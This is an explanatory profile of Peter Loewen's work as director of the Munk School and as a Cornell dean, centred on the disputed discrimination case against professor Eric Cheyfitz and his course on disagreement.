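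They also warned that politicians might promote robots as a replacement for immigrant workers, as Quebec's pro-independence Parti Québécois had already proposed. They thought the idea could catch on with American Republicans. But in their survey, people who expected AI to replace workers leaned Republican, and Republicans were more sceptical of AI when it threatened jobs. A Republican politician who promised robots instead of immigrants would please voters who want less immigration, but many of them might worry that the robots would take their jobs.

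## What did he do as head of the Munk School and as a dean at Cornell?

Before he took over the Munk School in November 2021, Loewen directed its Centre for the Study of the United States and then a separate School of Public Policy and Governance. He was leading that school in 2018 when the university merged it with the Munk School of Global Affairs to create the present Munk School.

He became the merged school's associate director for global engagement. In that role, he led discussions with thinkers from across the political spectrum, chaired a series on public sector leadership and helped organise two international colloquia. When the Munk School announced his promotion to director in September 2021, Melanie Woodin, the university's dean of arts and science, called him "instrumental in building the School as we know it today". Such announcements are usually complimentary, and Woodin gave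 no details of his part in the merger.

### What did he achieve as director?

Loewen was the third person to lead the Munk School in about a year. Michael Sabia had left in December 2020 to become Canada's deputy minister of finance, and Cheryl Misak had filled in since. According to its announcement, the school already had a strategic plan and was concentrating on four subjects: digital technology, the politics and economics of innovation, shifts in the global order, and where democracies are heading. Loewen said he would build on his predecessors' work and that his priorities were the degree programmes, public engagement and completing a building called the academic wood tower.

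The tower is the easiest of the three to check. Loewen hoped the 14-storey timber building on the university's main downtown campus would bring the whole school together and give it "a shared culture and sense of place". Builders had already put in the foundation and basement along with the sports centre next door. The university had begun raising the tower itself by January 22, 2024, more than two years into his term, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T constructing Canada’s tallest academic timber building* (2024). Loewen left that summer. The frame had reached eight storeys in June 2025 and ten in August, and was well past halfway in November, UrbanToronto (2025) reported. The University of Toronto expected to finish in 2026. UrbanToronto's *U of T*, an undated page about the project, lists it as under construction.

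The tower was unfinished when Loewen left, and it might still have been unfinished if he had stayed until his term ended in June 2026. This is little evidence of how good a manager he was, because a contractor, Pomerleau, was managing the construction.

The school launched new first-year courses in the autumn of 2023, including one on the politics of global surveillance and another called "The Economics of Birth, Death and Everything in Between". After Loewen left, his successor, Janice Stein, announced the larger changes to its programmes in *Democracy in turbulent times*, the school's annual report for 2024–25: a double degree with Columbia University and a partnership with the Harvard Kennedy School. Such agreements can take years to negotiate, so Loewen may have started the talks, but Stein did not say when they began.

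Public engagement is harder to judge. In *Welcome back from Professor Peter Loewen* (Loewen, 2023), a message to students at the start of his last academic year in Toronto, he said his priority was making sure they could "directly engage with the many speakers and discussions" the school hosted. He also encouraged them to get to know its fellows, who are practitioners in global affairs and public policy. The message is evidence of his aims, but it includes no figures on whether students met more speakers, or more of the public came to events, than before he took over.

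Stein, the school's founding director, returned as interim director on July 1, 2024. In November 2025, the university named a permanent successor, Mark Duggan, a Stanford economist who studies health care and large government programmes. His term runs from September 1, 2026, to June 30, 2031, according to Alsinawi and Sidhu's report in a Toronto student newspaper, *Professor Mark Duggan appointed Director of the Munk School*. Like Loewen, Duggan had already run a policy organisation, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, which he directed from 2015 to 2024, according to the Munk School. The school had an interim director for 26 months, after about 32 months under Loewen.

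### Cornell's money troubles

WHCU reported that Michael Kotlikoff, then Cornell's provost (its chief academic officer), announced Loewen's appointment after the executive committee of the university's trustees approved it. Loewen's five-year term should run until the summer of 2029. Kotlikoff has since become president, and Kavita Bala is now provost.

Cornell had financial trouble during Loewen's first year as dean. The federal government froze more than $1 billion of the university's funding during civil rights investigations, according to a New York Times report cited in WSKG's *Cornell officials say budget, staffing cuts to continue due to financial troubles* (2025). In August 2025 the university restricted hiring indefinitely and warned that it would have to reduce its workforce. On November 7 it reached a settlement that restored over $250 million. In return, Cornell agreed to pay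 the government $30 million and invest another $30 million in agricultural research, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2025).

These decisions applied to the whole university. In March 2026, Bala told the Faculty Senate, which represents professors, that the central hiring limits covered staff and administrators but not academic posts, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Kotlikoff, Bala Update Faculty Senate on Resilient Cornell, Student Code of Conduct* (2026). Bala also said that deans control their own academic budgets, according to *Kotlikoff Addresses Faculty Senate* (2026), an account of the same meeting in The Cornell Review, a conservative campus publication. That would make Loewen responsible for academic spending in Arts and Sciences, but neither article reported what he had decided to cut or protect.

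### The case against Eric Cheyfitz

In 2025 Loewen also had to deal with a discrimination complaint against Eric Cheyfitz, an 84-year-old professor of American studies. It grew into a dispute about who makes the final decision in misconduct cases at Cornell.

That spring Cheyfitz, an outspoken advocate for Palestinians, taught a course called "Gaza, Indigeneity, Resistance". Before it began, Kotlikoff had complained in an email, leaked in November 2024, that the course description gave a "radical, factually inaccurate, and biased view" of Israel's formation and the conflict. In late January 2025 Cheyfitz asked an Israeli graduate student to drop the course, and the student did. The student had recorded the conversation and used the recording in a complaint accusing Cheyfitz of discriminating based on nationality.

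Cheyfitz denied it. *Cornell Cut Classes by a Pro-Palestinian Professor* (Levin, 2025), an article in the progressive magazine *The Nation*, reports his claim that the student had been disruptive and that classmates had complained. His lawyer, Luna Droubi, said the classmates feared that the student was recording them to intimidate them. Nine members of the class later wrote to the student newspaper in support of Cheyfitz. The university did not charge the student with wrongdoing. The recording is not public, so it is unclear exactly what Cheyfitz said.

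Cornell's civil rights office reviewed the complaint in April and found that Cheyfitz had discriminated. According to Cheyfitz, the office then referred the case to Loewen, who recommended to the provost that Cornell suspend him for two semesters without pay. Loewen declined to comment.

Cheyfitz appealed to the Faculty Senate's committee on academic freedom. In June a panel of six professors unanimously found too little evidence of discrimination and wrote that the sanctions Loewen had recommended were "no longer warranted". One member of the committee told Levin anonymously that Cheyfitz had brought up the student's views in an "ambiguous" way. The member could not tell whether Cheyfitz had meant the student's opinions about Israel or the fact that the student was Israeli.

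The two bodies had used different standards of proof, so they could have read the evidence in the same way and still reached opposite findings. The civil rights office asked whether a "preponderance of the evidence" showed discrimination, meaning that it was more likely than not. The panel required "clear and convincing evidence", meaning that discrimination was highly probable. The second standard has no exact number in law, but suppose it means 75 percent. A panel that thought it 65 percent likely that Cheyfitz had discriminated would have to find against him under the first standard and clear him under the second.

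On August 8 Bala wrote to Cheyfitz that the panel's conclusion was inconsistent with "undisputed facts" and with the law, and that a two-semester unpaid suspension was "fully warranted". She had opened her own investigation, and another faculty panel was to hear a charge of unprofessional conduct on November 3. About a week before the autumn semester began, the university cancelled Cheyfitz's two courses, one on Native American fiction and one on Indigenous philosophies. Cornell's general counsel, Donica Varner, later said that this was not a suspension because Cheyfitz remained on full pay.

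Cheyfitz and Loewen signed an agreement on October 7 that ended the case before the hearing took place. Levin (2025), in *Cornell Drops Its Discrimination Case Against a Pro-Palestine Professor After Public Outcry*, reported the terms from a copy of the agreement. Cheyfitz would take paid leave until the end of June 2026 and then retire with full benefits. He could apply for emeritus status, but he gave up his right to sue Cornell over the case. He called the deal a "major victory" compared with the suspension and his retirement "obviously compelled", though he had planned to retire soon anyway. A university spokesperson said that the civil rights office's finding of discrimination still stood. Loewen said he could not comment on a personnel issue.

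### Did university policy bind the dean?

Under Cornell's Policy 6.4, which covers discrimination complaints, the dean "must accept the Committee's findings of fact and conclusions" but may change the sanctions it recommends. In *Cornell’s Actions Against Professor Cheyfitz Violate Academic Freedom*, a guest column in The Cornell Daily Sun, the academic freedom committee of Cornell's chapter of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) argued that the case should therefore have ended in June and accused Loewen of ignoring the policy.

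The critics' accounts differ on when Loewen made his recommendation. In the AAUP column, he announced it after the panel had cleared Cheyfitz. In Levin's account, he made it before the appeal. The panel's own report, which Levin obtained, supports the earlier date, because the panel could hardly have rejected sanctions that nobody had yet recommended. Loewen may also have repeated the recommendation later. (A summary of the case in Duke Law's *Cornell University* attributes it to the provost and the "dean of faculty", which is a different post at Cornell. That is probably a mistake.)

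A dean who recommends a penalty before an appeal has not defied its result, so if Levin's order of events is right, the complaint against Loewen is narrower. Droubi said that Loewen overruled the panel by forwarding the charge to Bala after the panel had rejected it.

One of Bala's two replies to the critics was that academic freedom does not extend to "denying a student access to an educational opportunity" because of the student's nationality or viewpoint. Few of the critics would dispute that principle. Their argument was about who decides whether a professor has done this, and it could be correct even if Cheyfitz did discriminate.

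Her other reply does address their argument. She said Cornell would break federal law if it accepted a finding based on the higher standard of proof. The law is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. If Bala was right, Loewen could not lawfully have followed the policy.

Professors and administrators argued about this at a Faculty Senate meeting on October 22, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Faculty Senate Resolution on Cheyfitz Controversy Faces Criticism From Professors, Administration* (2025). Katie King, head of the civil rights office, said that the higher standard was inconsistent with state and federal law. Risa Lieberwitz, a professor of labour relations who also signed the AAUP column, replied that Title VI requires universities to respond promptly to complaints but lets them choose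 their own procedures and burden of proof. The newspaper found no federal law that explicitly specifies when the lower standard applies. It cited a Supreme Court ruling that the lower standard is the default in civil litigation, though a faculty committee's proceedings are not civil litigation.

The critics have the stronger case on the policy's wording. The rule names the dean and, according to the AAUP chapter, has no exceptions. Levin also reported that Cornell's policy told the panel to use the higher standard, so the professors on it were following instructions. Sandra Babcock, a law professor, said that if the university thought the policy was unlawful, it could have amended it through the usual process, but should not do so "on the fly". The administration's legal argument may still be right, but a court is less likely to decide the question in Cheyfitz's case because he agreed not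 to sue.

John Parker, a professor of veterinary medicine who had voted to clear Cheyfitz, told the meeting that the higher standard was "the compelling reason" he did so. He said that if he had known what the university's lawyers later said about the law, "I would probably have rethought my vote." This supports Bala's view that the standard affected the result, at least for one of the six. It is also awkward for the administration, because university lawyers attended the hearing, yet Parker said that the committee heard about the problem only later and that the civil rights office had declined an invitation to speak to it.

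About 200 people co-sponsored the Senate resolution to censure Cornell's central administration. *Cornell Faculty Senate's vote to condemn university response*, an article on the conservative news site Campus Reform, reports that the resolution failed, but it also wrongly reports that Cornell suspended Cheyfitz. One sponsor said they could not contest the university's version of events because they did not have the same records. The vote is a poor guide to what professors thought of Loewen, since the resolution was aimed at the central administration.

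In March 2026 the Senate took up a proposal for a committee to review Policy 6.4. Kotlikoff supported it. According to The Cornell Review, he said the policy was robust but its procedures needed to match Cornell's obligations under Title VI. One aim of the review was to settle which standard of proof applies, since the university's documents give different standards. If Cornell settles this, a future dean should not have to choose between the policy and the administration's reading of the law.

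### A course called "Disagreement"

By then Loewen was teaching undergraduates how to argue in "Disagreement", a course he had created. He told The Cornell Daily Sun in an email that he thinks disagreements are "at the heart of a healthy university and [a] healthy democracy", and that he wanted students to learn how to "handle challenge and tense debate". In the spring of 2024, before he arrived, protesters had set up an encampment on campus to demand that Cornell call for a ceasefire in Gaza and divest from companies supporting the war. Later, campus police detained or arrested 17 protesters at a university event on peace in the Middle East.

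The course is worth one credit and is open to undergraduates in any subject. In February 2026 it had 132 students. They attend a main lecture and meet in smaller sections, one led by the mathematician Tara Holm. Loewen teaches it with Davide Napoli, an expert on debate in ancient Athens, and professors from across the college. The guests were to include the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat and academics from four other universities, one of them in Singapore.

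Students debate whether the university should make them read Shakespeare, whether capitalism is good, how to set speed limits and how to decide the size of a family. Holm told the newspaper that these questions "don't have correct answers" and that students need to be comfortable disagreeing. Some students hoped to get closer to agreement. One called the course a rare chance to find middle ground, and another thought people who have informed conversations find they agree on more than they expected.

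Loewen's research with Amsalem and Merkley gives some reason to expect the course to help, since Canadians who talked politics with a mixed group were less hostile to other parties' supporters. But a class differs from a conversation between friends or colleagues, and people who sign up for a course on disagreement probably mind disagreement less than most people do.

None of the topics Loewen listed was about Gaza, the subject that had divided the campus most, but he was giving examples, so it may have come up in class. It also makes sense to start with speed limits, because students can practise arguing about them without feeling that they are defending their family or their country. Using the same skills is harder when they do feel that way.
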